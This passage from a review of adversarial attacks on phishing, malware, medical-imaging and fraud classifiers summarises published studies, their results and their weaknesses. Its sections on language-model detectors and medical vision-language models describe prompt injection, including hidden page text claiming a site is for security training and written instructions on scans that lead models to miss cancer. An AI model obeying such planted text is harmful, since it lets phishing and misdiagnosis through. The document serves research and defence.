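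The 2024 paper also tested 37 new changes to the code, 24 of which a phisher could make without access to the detector. One of them, adding a large block of hidden content, cut the DeltaPhish random forest's detection rate from 0.945 to 0.037. That is about as damaging as overwriting the features, and it takes almost no effort. The low-effort attacks in 2022 therefore had mild effects partly because of which changes the researchers had happened to try. Changes that visitors would notice, such as a new font colour, did much less damage.

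No single change worked against every detector. When the researchers encoded the whole code of the pages, detectors trained on DeltaPhish code features caught every page. On Zenodo, the same encoding with line breaks removed got every page past the detectors that use only code features. A phisher who can't see the detector's output has no way to know which case applies.

The researchers built all of these detectors themselves from published features, and none of the detectors examined a screenshot. They also assumed that no blocklist already included the page. The tests measure how a particular change affects a particular model, not how long an evasive page would stay useful.

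### What feedback adds

An attacker who can see the detector's score can discard the changes that backfire. Montaruli and colleagues built such an attack in 2023, with changes designed to neutralise each of the 22 code features used in *SpacePhish*. The search begins with 11 changes that need making only once, such as hiding an element in a way the detector doesn't check. It tries them in turn and keeps each one that lowers the score. Five other changes, which add links of various kinds, can be repeated. In each round the search tries all five and keeps the best if it improves on the previous score. With a budget of Q queries, the number of rounds is

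R = (Q − 11) / 5

so a budget of 36 queries allows five rounds.

The researchers attacked six detectors with 100 phishing pages from DeltaPhish, after setting each detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of legitimate pages. The detectors caught between 72 and 97 per cent of the unaltered phishing pages, but none after about 30 queries per page. The one-off changes cut the detection rate to below half for five of the six detectors. Adding 50 hidden links without feedback from the detector lowered the strongest detector's rate only from 97 to 96 per cent.

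Three of the detectors also used the page's address, which the attack did not change, but they failed too. They evidently relied so heavily on the code features that a normal-looking page outweighed a suspicious address.

Besides receiving feedback, the attack had the large advantage of targeting every code feature that these detectors read. Montaruli and colleagues call it black-box because the search uses only the score. A company that keeps some of its detector's features secret would be harder to attack this way. Many companies also wouldn't reveal a score, and a phisher who posts a link on social media doesn't know which detector each victim's browser or employer uses. Montaruli and colleagues reply that attackers can query some detectors through online scanning services and could otherwise get feedback from a surrogate. They left tests of production detectors to later work.

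Choosing the best next change can lead the search into a dead end, or to more changes than it needs. Three researchers at the University of Palermo, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, in *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques* (2026), compared three methods that look further ahead. Beam search keeps the three most promising versions of a page at each step. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that makes the score worse, which lets it escape a dead end. If the score rises by Δ, the probability of accepting the change is

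P = exp(−Δ / T)

where T, the "temperature", falls as the search goes on, so that bad changes become less and less acceptable. Monte Carlo tree search tries out several sequences of changes before it commits to the next one.

The team used the same set of page changes as Montaruli and colleagues and checked that screenshots before and after were identical. It reports that average detection fell from 0.80 to 0.05 on Zenodo. On DeltaPhish, it fell from 0.82 to 0.03, and the attack made up to 70 per cent fewer changes than competing attacks. The paper calls these figures detection rates, but they may be averages of its main measure of success, the probability of phishing that the model assigns to a page. If so, 0.05 does not mean that the detectors caught 5 per cent of the pages.

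Looking ahead reduces the number of changes to the page but can take more queries, so an attacker who has to avoid notice while querying might prefer the cruder search. Fewer changes might matter more to an attacker who expects the operator to check for unusual pages, since Lo Re and colleagues found that their pages stayed closer to the originals by two of the usual measures, the number of features changed and the total change.

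### The MLSEC contests

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), a yearly contest run by security companies, added phishing to its challenges in 2021. Contestants alter the code of phishing pages to get them past detectors built by others. Two entries that year won places with 320 and 608 queries, using only human knowledge of web pages, without computing gradients or running an automated search.

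The 2022 contest had ten pages and eight detectors that examined only the pages' code. Each altered page had to look exactly like the original, and the detectors returned a probability that it was phishing. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti added their 50 invisible links to the pages, without using the returned probabilities to improve the attack. On average, the links lowered the probability by only 3.4 per cent. Two detectors were more sensitive, and on one page the probability from both fell from 0.90 to 0.43, below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

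The large hidden block again had a much larger effect, but only on some detectors. It cut two detectors' average confidence that the pages were phishing from about 0.9 to 0.02, and lowered two others' to just over 0.5. The remaining four detectors' confidence rose very slightly. In another test, a pair of invisible changes lowered the confidence of all eight detectors, four of them to below 0.5.

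The contest is a better test than a study in which the same team builds both the attack and the detector. But contestants are allowed to query the detectors and see exact scores, which phishers usually can't do. The organisers also judge only whether the page looks the same and gets past the models. Contestants don't have to host the page, keep it off a blocklist or persuade a victim to use it.

### Detectors that look at the page

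Changes to a page's code shouldn't affect a detector that analyzes how the page looks to a visitor. Reference-based detectors do this using a list of brands with their logos and genuine domains. One neural network finds the logo and login form in a screenshot, a second compares the logo with the list, and a third checks whether the page asks for a password. If the logo matches a bank's but the address doesn't belong to the bank, the detector reports phishing. DynaPhish, a recent system of this kind, also searches the web for unfamiliar logos and types random passwords into login forms, because a site that accepts any password is probably fake.

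The developers of several reference-based phishing detectors had reported that a defence called StepReLU kept the success rate of adversarial perturbations near zero. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) attacked DynaPhish and its predecessor PhishIntention with StepReLU in place and succeeded 84.1 to 95.6 per cent of the time. The results differ mainly because of how the earlier tests were done.

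A standard neural network passes many of its internal values through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. StepReLU also rounds positive values up to the next multiple of a fixed step α:

f(x) = max(0, α⌈x/α⌉)

With α = 0.1, values of 0.62 and 0.63 both round up to 0.7. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, as with a decision tree, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. But rounding barely changes what the network computes, so the harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can, for example, calculate the gradient as if the network used ordinary ReLU, then test the result on the real network. Researchers call this kind of defence gradient masking, and had been warning against it for years.

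Roh and colleagues found other faults in the earlier evaluations. Some relied on weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. The evaluation of PhishIntention used a stronger attack, but the implementation was incorrect. When Roh and colleagues corrected the error, the network that finds logos and forms showed no robustness. Earlier researchers had also tested the networks one at a time, so they could not tell whether a page that fooled one network would get past the whole detector.

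Roh and colleagues tested complete phishing detectors on altered pages. One attack stopped the first network from finding any objects, so the next network had no logo to compare. Adding more networks does little good against this attack if they all depend on the first. A second attack tried to fool all the later networks at once, and a third covered part of the logo, which requires no knowledge of the model. The attacks had to survive practical steps, such as resizing the screenshot and rounding each pixel to a whole number. Recall, the share of phishing pages that the detector catches, fell to between 0.03 and 0.33.

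The results mostly concern a white-box attacker, which is a reasonable way to test a claim of robustness, but few phishers have that much knowledge of the detector. The researchers also allow some perturbations that people could see, reasoning that these detectors usually run without anyone watching. However, victims do look at the page, so an attack that visibly damages a logo could fool fewer of them. Logos with simple text and little decoration were harder to attack, which suggests that success also depends on the brand.

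### Detectors built on language models

A large language model can judge whether a page is phishing by reading its address, code and screenshot together, without a fixed list of features or brands. This flexibility also makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the input so that the model treats it as an instruction instead of data. The attacker can do this without gradients by adding a sentence to the page that the model will read but a visitor won't notice.

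Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested this on imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. They wrote 25 messages and tried each in eight places, including page descriptions, code comments and faint text, with a separate page for each combination of brand, message and place (2,000 in total). Every page had a random, meaningless domain name, which should have made the phishing easy to recognise. Without the messages, all four models gave the right answer every time.

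The researchers then sampled 25 real phishing sites that all four models had also recognised. They made nine versions of each site by putting each of three kinds of message in three different places, which gave 225 pages. The table shows the attack success rate when the models were asked only whether the site was phishing (minimal prompt) and when they were told what to inspect (detailed prompt).

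| Model | Imitation pages, minimal prompt | Imitation pages, detailed prompt | Real sites, minimal prompt | Real sites, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 45.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 62.2% |

These percentages do not show how often a model called a phishing page safe. Koide and colleagues counted every response other than a valid "phishing" verdict as a success for the attacker:

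success rate = (number of pages with y ≠ true) / N

where y is the verdict the software extracts from the model's answer and N is the number of pages. Refusals and malformed outputs count, because they would break an automated system that expects a clean answer. Of the 25 messages, 12 aimed mainly to cause such failures, for instance by requesting the wrong output format or a huge amount of text. An operator could block any page that produces no valid verdict, and those attacks would then fail, though attackers could still slow the system down or make it more expensive to run.

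Some of the failures were plain errors of judgement. The most effective messages claimed that the page was for education, research or security training. A human analyst would ask why a training exercise needed a random domain and a copy of a brand's login page. With the minimal prompt, these messages succeeded on 58.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-5 and 97.3 per cent against Grok 4 Fast. They accounted for about 233 of GPT-5's 798 failures on the imitation pages.

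Text hidden from visitors generally worked better than faint text on the page. Faint text worked better against models with good vision, because weaker ones couldn't read it. Messages placed only in the web address succeeded in 20.0 per cent of 200 attempts against GPT-5 and 33.5 per cent against Grok 4 Fast, but never against Gemma 3, the smallest model.

Some published detectors use a language model only for a narrow task, such as naming the brand or deciding whether a page asks for a password. In a test with 40 screenshots, attacks on these tasks succeeded between 2.5 per cent (one page) and 25 per cent of the time. The test shows that narrow tasks are vulnerable too, but it is too small to give more than a rough estimate of how vulnerable.

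The rates on real sites are not directly comparable with those on imitation pages, because the mix of messages was different, but they show that the problem isn't limited to pages built in a laboratory. Koide and colleagues used simple attacks and did not adapt their messages to each model's answers, so a persistent attacker might do better. However, they did not test whether visitors would notice the text, and a search of real phishing sites found no clear case of the technique. Newer models have since appeared, and the percentages apply only to the four that were tested. The team's defence, InjectDefuser, lowered the rate for all four.

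### Malware has to run

Attackers have less freedom to alter malware than phishing pages. A phishing page with a damaged line of code may still collect passwords, but a program with one wrong instruction may crash before it does any harm. Most attackers therefore leave the working code alone and add material that the computer never executes. On Windows, they can append bytes to the end of a program or put them in a new section of the file. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a similar attack on detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, where adding a few junk bytes to the computers' traffic was enough to evade detection.

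This limits what an attacker can do to the features. Many Android detectors record, as 1 or 0, whether an app contains each of thousands of items, such as permissions and function calls. An attacker who only adds material can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0, so the score can fall only through features with negative weights. Suppose a linear detector flags any app with a score above 0, a malicious app scores +2.0, and each harmless-looking feature has a weight of −0.25. Adding nine of these features lowers the score to −0.25. If the code that carries them also adds features with a combined weight of +0.5, the attacker needs 11 to reach the same score.

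Pierazzi and colleagues carried out this kind of attack with Android apps. They transplanted code from harmless apps into malware and placed it behind conditions that are never true, so the phone never runs it. The altered apps evaded DREBIN, a well-known linear detector, and a hardened version of it that spreads its weights over more features so that an attacker has to add more of them.

Later attacks needed less knowledge of the detector. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, injected content from harmless programs into malware and used a detector's outputs to choose what to add. They evaded two Windows detectors with few queries, even when the detectors returned only a label. On Android, Bostani and Moonsamy (2024), in *EvadeDroid*, transplanted code from harmless apps that resembled the malware. They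 evaded five detectors 80 to 95 per cent of the time, using one to nine queries on average. That is fewer than Montaruli and colleagues needed for a phishing page, even though apps break more easily than web pages when altered.

These detectors all examine a file without running it. Many security products also run suspicious programs in an isolated environment or watch what they do on the user's computer. Adding code that never executes doesn't change that behaviour, so these products may still catch malware that gets past the first check once it starts to encrypt files or contact its operator.

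## Laboratory attacks on medical classifiers

Medical image models are as easy to fool as phishing detectors once an attacker can alter the image. But it is less obvious who could alter a scan, or why they would cheat this way.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three models based on ResNet-50, a standard image network. They trained one to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in photographs of moles. They attacked the models with projected gradient descent and with an adversarial patch, a visible pattern designed to work on any image. They also developed both attacks on a surrogate model. As a control, they pasted in patches made from the ordinary images that the model most confidently assigned to the attack's target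 class. The table shows the models' remaining accuracy.

| | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent, made on a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, made on a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The control shows that covering part of the image does not explain the failures. The surrogate model had the same architecture as the target, which made the attack easier. Finlayson and colleagues considered this shared architecture realistic because nearly all the leading medical models of the time were adapted from the same few networks.

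### The billing motive

Finlayson and colleagues argued that the likely attackers are people inside the health system who want money. In the United States, insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes for diagnoses and procedures, and some providers already "upcode", billing for something more expensive than what they did. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) described how this might escalate. If an insurer paid for the removal of a mole only when a classifier classified it as malignant, a dishonest dermatologist might first send a picture of another patient's mole. If the insurer then checked that the picture belonged to the right patient, the dermatologist could perturb the picture of the right patient's mole, which would still pass the identity check. An audit might not help in borderline cases, because experts often disagree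 about the diagnosis.

Sabotage seemed less plausible to Finlayson. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he told Axios (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019).

The billing argument depends on insurers letting a classifier decide claims from images that the provider supplies. In 2019 this was mostly a forecast. Many insurers were beginning to ask for images or text to support claims, but that doesn't mean a classifier decided those claims. Finlayson and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care.

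Changing the record is usually easier than perturbing the image. Some doctors exaggerate the length of an anaesthetic, which requires no knowledge of the insurer's model. Others choose, from several accurate billing codes, the ones insurers are more likely to accept. The 2019 article cites advice from the Endocrine Society, a professional body, that doctors treating patients with obesity should bill for the diseases that make up "metabolic syndrome", such as high blood pressure, because insurers are likely to refuse a claim for the syndrome itself. A doctor can defend a choice of codes as a matter of judgement, but would struggle to explain calculated noise in an image file. Perturbing the image makes sense only if the insurer trusts the image more than the record and the simpler tricks have stopped working.

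The motive for an attack is stronger in drug trials, where there may be no billing code to change instead. In another hypothetical scenario, a regulator lets an algorithm measure tumours before and after treatment, and a company perturbs the later scans to make its drug look effective.

The dermatologist in the example owns the camera and can alter the picture at any stage. As one defence, Finlayson and colleagues propose that the camera store a hash, a short code computed from the file, when it takes the picture. Any later change to the file would give a different hash. The hash wouldn't reveal a patch stuck to the lens or a camera held at a carefully chosen angle, and the defence works only if the provider can't tamper with the camera's software.

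Outsiders have fewer opportunities. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals receive many scans from outside practices, sometimes on unprotected discs, and may send them on to a company that runs the model. An attacker could intervene at either point, or install a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer. But an intruder who can change images inside a hospital's systems may also be able to change written reports or lock the files for ransom, without needing to fool a classifier.

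### Are medical images easier to attack?

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) describes attacks on models for the same three tasks and reports that medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs. Projected gradient descent reduced accuracy from between 88 and 94 per cent to below 0.5 per cent while changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, about one step in an ordinary 8-bit image. According to the paper, attacks on photographs often need changes of more than 8/255.

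The comparison is unfair because the figure for photographs comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label, out of a thousand in the case of ImageNet. The medical models had between two and four classes, and any wrong label counted as a success. The chest model was also weak before it was attacked. It was 94 per cent accurate, but its AUC was only 0.61. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. High accuracy with such a low AUC suggests that most of the X-rays were healthy and that the model classified most of them as healthy.

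Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the vulnerability. The first is that medical images are full of fine biological texture, so a network may respond to large areas that have nothing to do with the disease. The second, to which they give more weight, is that networks designed for a thousand kinds of everyday object are too complex for a simple medical task. In their plots, the loss around individual images rose much more steeply for medical images than for photographs. This fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it, since they did not train simpler networks for comparison.

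The attacks were also easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise altered images from the values in one of the network's last layers. It reached an AUC above 0.98 for every attack on every type of image, whereas detectors for photographs often stay below 0.80 for some attacks. A detector trained on one kind of attack also recognised the others. The researchers attribute the ease of detection to where the perturbations take effect. In a photograph of a cat, an attack moved the network's focus from the ear to the face, so it stayed on the cat. In medical images the focus moved from the diseased area to irrelevant tissue, which produced unusual values inside the network.

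These attacks targeted only the diagnostic model and did not try to evade the detector. Ma and colleagues expected that perturbations aimed at diseased tissue might fool both. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) pursue this idea in *LatAtk*, which uses one network to outline the lesion and a second to generate a perturbation inside that outline. The second network learns to disrupt the features that matter most to a surrogate model while preserving the image's texture. They report that LatAtk transfers better and is harder to notice than earlier attacks on skin and retina images. Preserving the texture helps hide the change from people but does not guarantee that the values inside the attacked network look normal. According to Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, Yao and colleagues addressed that problem more directly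 with a constraint that can be added to any attack to hide its traces inside the network.

Models that detect specific signs of disease may be harder to fool. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on eye-image models, describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues used a surrogate model to perturb images. The accuracy of an ordinary network fell by 45 per cent, while that of a hybrid system based on detecting lesions fell by 0.6 per cent. However, the surrogate was an ordinary network, so an attack designed for the hybrid system might reduce its accuracy more.

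An attacker can also limit the number of pixels changed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) looked for a single pixel that would change the label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels offers about 842 billion combinations of position and colour, so they used an evolutionary search with 100 candidates per round and up to 100 rounds, or up to about 10,000 queries per image. They found such a pixel for most of the medical images they tested. In an earlier study of lung nodules that Apostolidis and Papakostas cite, one-pixel attacks reduced accuracy by only 2 to 3 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the fast gradient sign method.

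### One perturbation for many images

Most of these attacks require a new calculation for each image, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to every image, for example through altered software on a scanner. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested such patterns on seven network architectures.

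The calculation starts with an empty pattern ρ. The program picks a training image x, finds a small change Δ that pushes x + ρ towards a wrong label, and updates the pattern:

ρ ← Π(ρ + Δ)

The projection Π keeps the pattern within its size limit. The program repeats this with other images and stops after a set number of rounds. Hirano and colleagues then measured the share of new images whose label changed:

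fooling rate = (number of images with C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x)) / N

where C is the label the model gives and N is the number of images. The table shows the results when they capped the change to each pixel value.

| Images | Number of classes | Largest change, on a 255-point scale | Fooling rate, Inception V3 | Random pattern of the same size | Range across seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 9.5 | 90.0% | 11.8% | 82.9–90.3% |
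| Retinal scans | 4 | 15.2 | 73.9% | 3.4% | 72.3–74.9% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 2 | 10.1 | 79.8% | 3.0% | 49.3–79.8% |

The paper describes the retinal task as diabetic retinopathy, but the task's four classes are swelling caused by diabetes, two signs of another disease (macular degeneration), and a normal retina.

The lowest fooling rates for chest X-rays, around 50 per cent, came from two networks that labelled nearly every attacked image as normal. Half of the test images were already normal, so their labels didn't change. For a patient with pneumonia, a network that labels every image as normal is as bad as one with a much higher fooling rate.

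A universal pattern has to be about 10 to 15 times as strong as the perturbations that Ma and colleagues calculated for individual images, but Hirano and colleagues describe theirs as almost imperceptible. They could also choose which wrong label the model gave. One pattern made Inception V3 label 94.4 per cent of skin images as melanoma, compared with 12.2 per cent for a random pattern. A dishonest dermatologist could use such a pattern on every patient, but it would have to be made for the insurer's network, because patterns seldom worked on a different architecture. Retraining on perturbed images cut one fooling rate for the retinal model from 70.2 to 13.1 per cent, but for skin images the rate fell only from 92.2 to 82.1 per cent.

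### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a line. If an attacker changes each point on the line separately, the line can look jagged in a way that a real recording would not. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) therefore describes smooth perturbations. The target was a network that classified short recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), another rhythm or noise.

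Han, Hu and colleagues published the work in a medical journal the following year as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). According to Medical Xpress (2020), the model misread 74 per cent of the altered tracings, while two clinicians mislabelled 1.4 per cent. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker would need direct access to the data, which is unlikely with a real device such as a smartphone. They advise particular care with recordings that someone had a reason to alter and may have altered.

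In a similar experiment, *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists looked at 12 original ECG tracings and 36 altered ones in random order. They gave every altered tracing the same label as its original and thought the small changes might be noise from the instrument. The researchers suggest the labels stayed the same because most of the changes fell in the troughs of the line, while the cardiologists judged the rhythm by the distance between peaks. A doctor reading the tracing would therefore probably correct the model's error, but would have no reason to suspect an attack.

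### Pathology slides

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, asked whether a different type of network would be more robust. They trained two models on microscope slides from 897 patients to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, then tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. One was a ResNet, a convolutional network that combines information from small neighbouring areas of an image. The other was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and can relate distant patches directly. The table shows their AUC under projected gradient descent.

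| | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |

On a harder stomach cancer task, the ResNet's AUC fell from 0.782 to zero under the strongest of these attacks. A larger convolutional network with more pretraining was generally no more robust than the ResNet. The vision transformer also has more parameters than the ResNet, so Ma and colleagues' explanation that large networks are fragile must be incomplete.

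Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers for pathology because of this built-in protection, but it works mainly against extremely small perturbations. If ε is on the usual scale of 0 to 1, even the strongest attack in the table changes a pixel by less than half a step of an 8-bit image. Saving the altered image in an 8-bit file would round the change away, so the attacker would have to insert it after the software opens the file. With ε at 0.1, which would survive rounding, the attack succeeded on 64 per cent of image tiles against the ResNet and 61 per cent against the transformer. The researchers considered attacks of that size less practical because people might see them, but observers in their own test began to notice the noise only at 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer.

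More recent work also makes transformers look less safe. Pathology researchers now often use foundation models, which are large networks, mostly transformers, trained on vast numbers of slides and used as a basis for many tasks. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a single noise pattern that disrupts the features such a model extracts, without aiming for any particular diagnosis. They calculated it on one model, and it also reduced the accuracy of six others. On tumour images from a collection not used to make the pattern, accuracy fell by between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues measured the pattern's size limit on a different scale from the 2022 study and probably allowed much larger changes. Their result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding about tiny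 perturbations, but it shows that using a transformer is not a sufficient defence.

### Text hidden in images

A vision-language model accepts images and text together, so an attacker can write an instruction on a scan instead of calculating a perturbation. Clusmann and colleagues tested prompt injection on CT scans, microscope slides, photographs of skin and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They instructed the model to describe the organ as healthy, placing the instruction in the accompanying text, the image itself or the image before it. The table shows how often four general-purpose models missed the cancer.

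| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues measured the attack's success only by the increase in missed cancers, which gave success rates of 33 to 67 per cent. This is stricter than the measure Koide and colleagues used for phishing pages, which counted any invalid answer as a success. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, easily overlooked tiny or faint text worked about as well as large, clear text. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models.

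The figures are rough because they come from only 18 patients. Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of obvious cancers, so a hospital would have had little reason to rely on them. All four models date from 2024 and have newer successors.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer models that analyse video of operations. The study tested four models on 100 clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a surgical needle. False text shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust of the four, from 80 to 50 per cent, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70 to 16 per cent. Brief text at the start of a clip did less damage, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71 per cent.

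The text could also cause false alarms. In clips without bleeding, adding text that reported it cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70 to 3 per cent. Text disguised as information from the surgical equipment was generally less effective than an obvious caption, but equally effective against one model. To add such text, an attacker would have to gain access to the video between the endoscope and the model, for instance by intercepting it on its way to a cloud service.

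Text-only medical language models have a similar problem. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes how altered instructions or training led models to recommend ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. The researchers suggest that drug companies or health providers could have a commercial motive for such changes, as in the billing argument, but here no one needs to alter a scan.

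### Medical devices and ordinary noise

The researchers in these studies attacked research models or general-purpose models that anyone can use, not diagnostic devices that a regulator had cleared or a company was selling. Some of the models had the same architecture as models in clinical use, but a complete device may also resize, filter or reject images before they reach its model. The experiments don't show how many perturbations would survive those steps. According to Medical Xpress, the researchers who attacked the ECG model wanted AI-based devices tested for such weaknesses before approval.

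Devices have to handle poor-quality inputs even without an attack. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* describes noise as an established cause of ECG reading errors by both clinicians and software. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski mention uneven lighting and grainy noise in retinal photographs. A change of scanner or heavy file compression can also alter an image enough to affect a model.

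Such faults differ from attacks because nobody chooses them to fool the model. This difference matters, because Hirano and colleagues' random patterns changed far fewer labels than calculated patterns of the same size. Tsai and colleagues blur this distinction by comparing their one-pixel attack to a scanner with one faulty pixel. Their search tried thousands of pixels and values to find a harmful one, whereas a faulty pixel is in one arbitrary place. Still, a random pattern changed 11.8 per cent of the skin model's labels, which would be a serious problem in a clinic even without an attacker.

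Hospitals can embed an invisible watermark in a scan to protect the patient's details and reveal tampering, but Apostolidis and Papakostas found that watermarks reduced the accuracy of models that look for COVID-19 in CT scans by almost 50 per cent. They reported the most damaging position for each watermark, so an ordinary one would probably do less harm. Even the weakest watermark they tried still reduced one model's accuracy by 12.2 per cent, and a hospital that adds watermarks would apply them to every scan.

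## Laboratory attacks on fraud and credit models

A card thief controls much less of a classifier's input than an intruder who can alter a scan, because the bank supplies many of the entries from its own records.

The model receives each payment as one row of a table. Some entries are amounts, some are categories such as the card's brand, and many are counts, totals and averages of the customer's earlier payments. Software usually turns a category into a group of entries, with one set to 1 and the rest to 0, so a row perturbed to 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard doesn't match any real card. Banks often use tree-based models, such as random forests or XGBoost, because they do well on such tables.

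### Measuring detection when fraud is rare

In one widely used public collection of card payments, 492 out of 284,807 are fraudulent, or 0.17 per cent. Accuracy is almost useless with so few frauds, so researchers instead use the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real frauds. The area averages it over all levels of recall, the share of frauds that the model catches:

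area = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

Here Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall when the model flags the k highest-scoring payments. Suppose two of ten payments are fraudulent, and the model ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second. Each fraud adds 0.5 to recall, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If an attacker pushes the two frauds down to fifth and tenth place, the area falls to 0.20.

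Random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve about equal to the share of frauds in the data. An area of 0.20 is therefore no better than guessing if 20 per cent of the records are fraudulent, but far better if 0.17 per cent are.

### A loan record that has to add up

Credit models have a similar structure, and their records often contain entries that depend on one another. Lending Club, a US company that arranged loans online, published records that include the amount of each loan, the interest rate, the term and the monthly instalment. With a monthly rate r and a term of t months,

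instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attacker changes the amount to 9,800, the instalment must become 325.50. A record that still shows 332.14 is invalid, and a simple check would reject it before the model ran.

An attack can avoid this by recalculating the instalment after every step. The attacker then can't change the instalment separately, but the change to the amount remains. A real borrower could make the same change by asking for 200 less.

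### FraudBench

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much the measured success of an attack depends on when researchers enforce such rules. They used four public data sets and three kinds of model: a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. They ran a version of projected gradient descent against the neural network in four ways:

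- The attack ignores the rules.
- The attack ignores the rules, and the researchers discard invalid records afterwards.
- The attack repairs the record after each step, for example by recalculating the instalment.
- The attack repairs the record and also uses a mask, so that it changes only what a borrower or fraudster controls.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve and the number of valid flips, both averaged over three runs. A valid flip is a record that satisfies all the rules and gets a different label after the attack.

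| Data set | Share of positives | Area, no attack | Area, rules ignored | Valid flips, filtered afterwards | Valid flips, repaired during attack | Valid flips, repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card payments) | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club (loan defaults) | 20.0% | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
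| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club data, filtering left only 3.7 valid flips and an area of 0.306, almost the same as without an attack. These figures make the model look safer than it was, because the attack was not designed to keep records valid and nearly all of the discarded records failed for that reason. A version designed to keep them valid produced hundreds of times as many valid flips with the same limit on the size of the change. The area fell to 0.105, practically the lowest possible when a fifth of the loans default, which means the model ranked nearly every bad loan as safer than nearly every good one.

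The mask had opposite effects on the two largest counts. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to whether the attacker controls the features the model relies on. Borrowers supply their own income and the amount and purpose of the loan, and the Lending Club model relies heavily on such entries. In IEEE-CIS, most of the useful information is in fields the attacker can't set. With those fields frozen, the area was 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack.

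This explains why the mask didn't protect the Lending Club model, but not why the number of valid flips rose. The mask probably made more of the flips valid without making the attack stronger. With repairs alone, 73.2 per cent of the flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total, nearly the same as with the mask. The repair step enforced only the instalment formula, so the invalid flips must have broken other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. Credit bureaus supply those numbers, so the mask would have frozen them and stopped the attack from breaking that rule.

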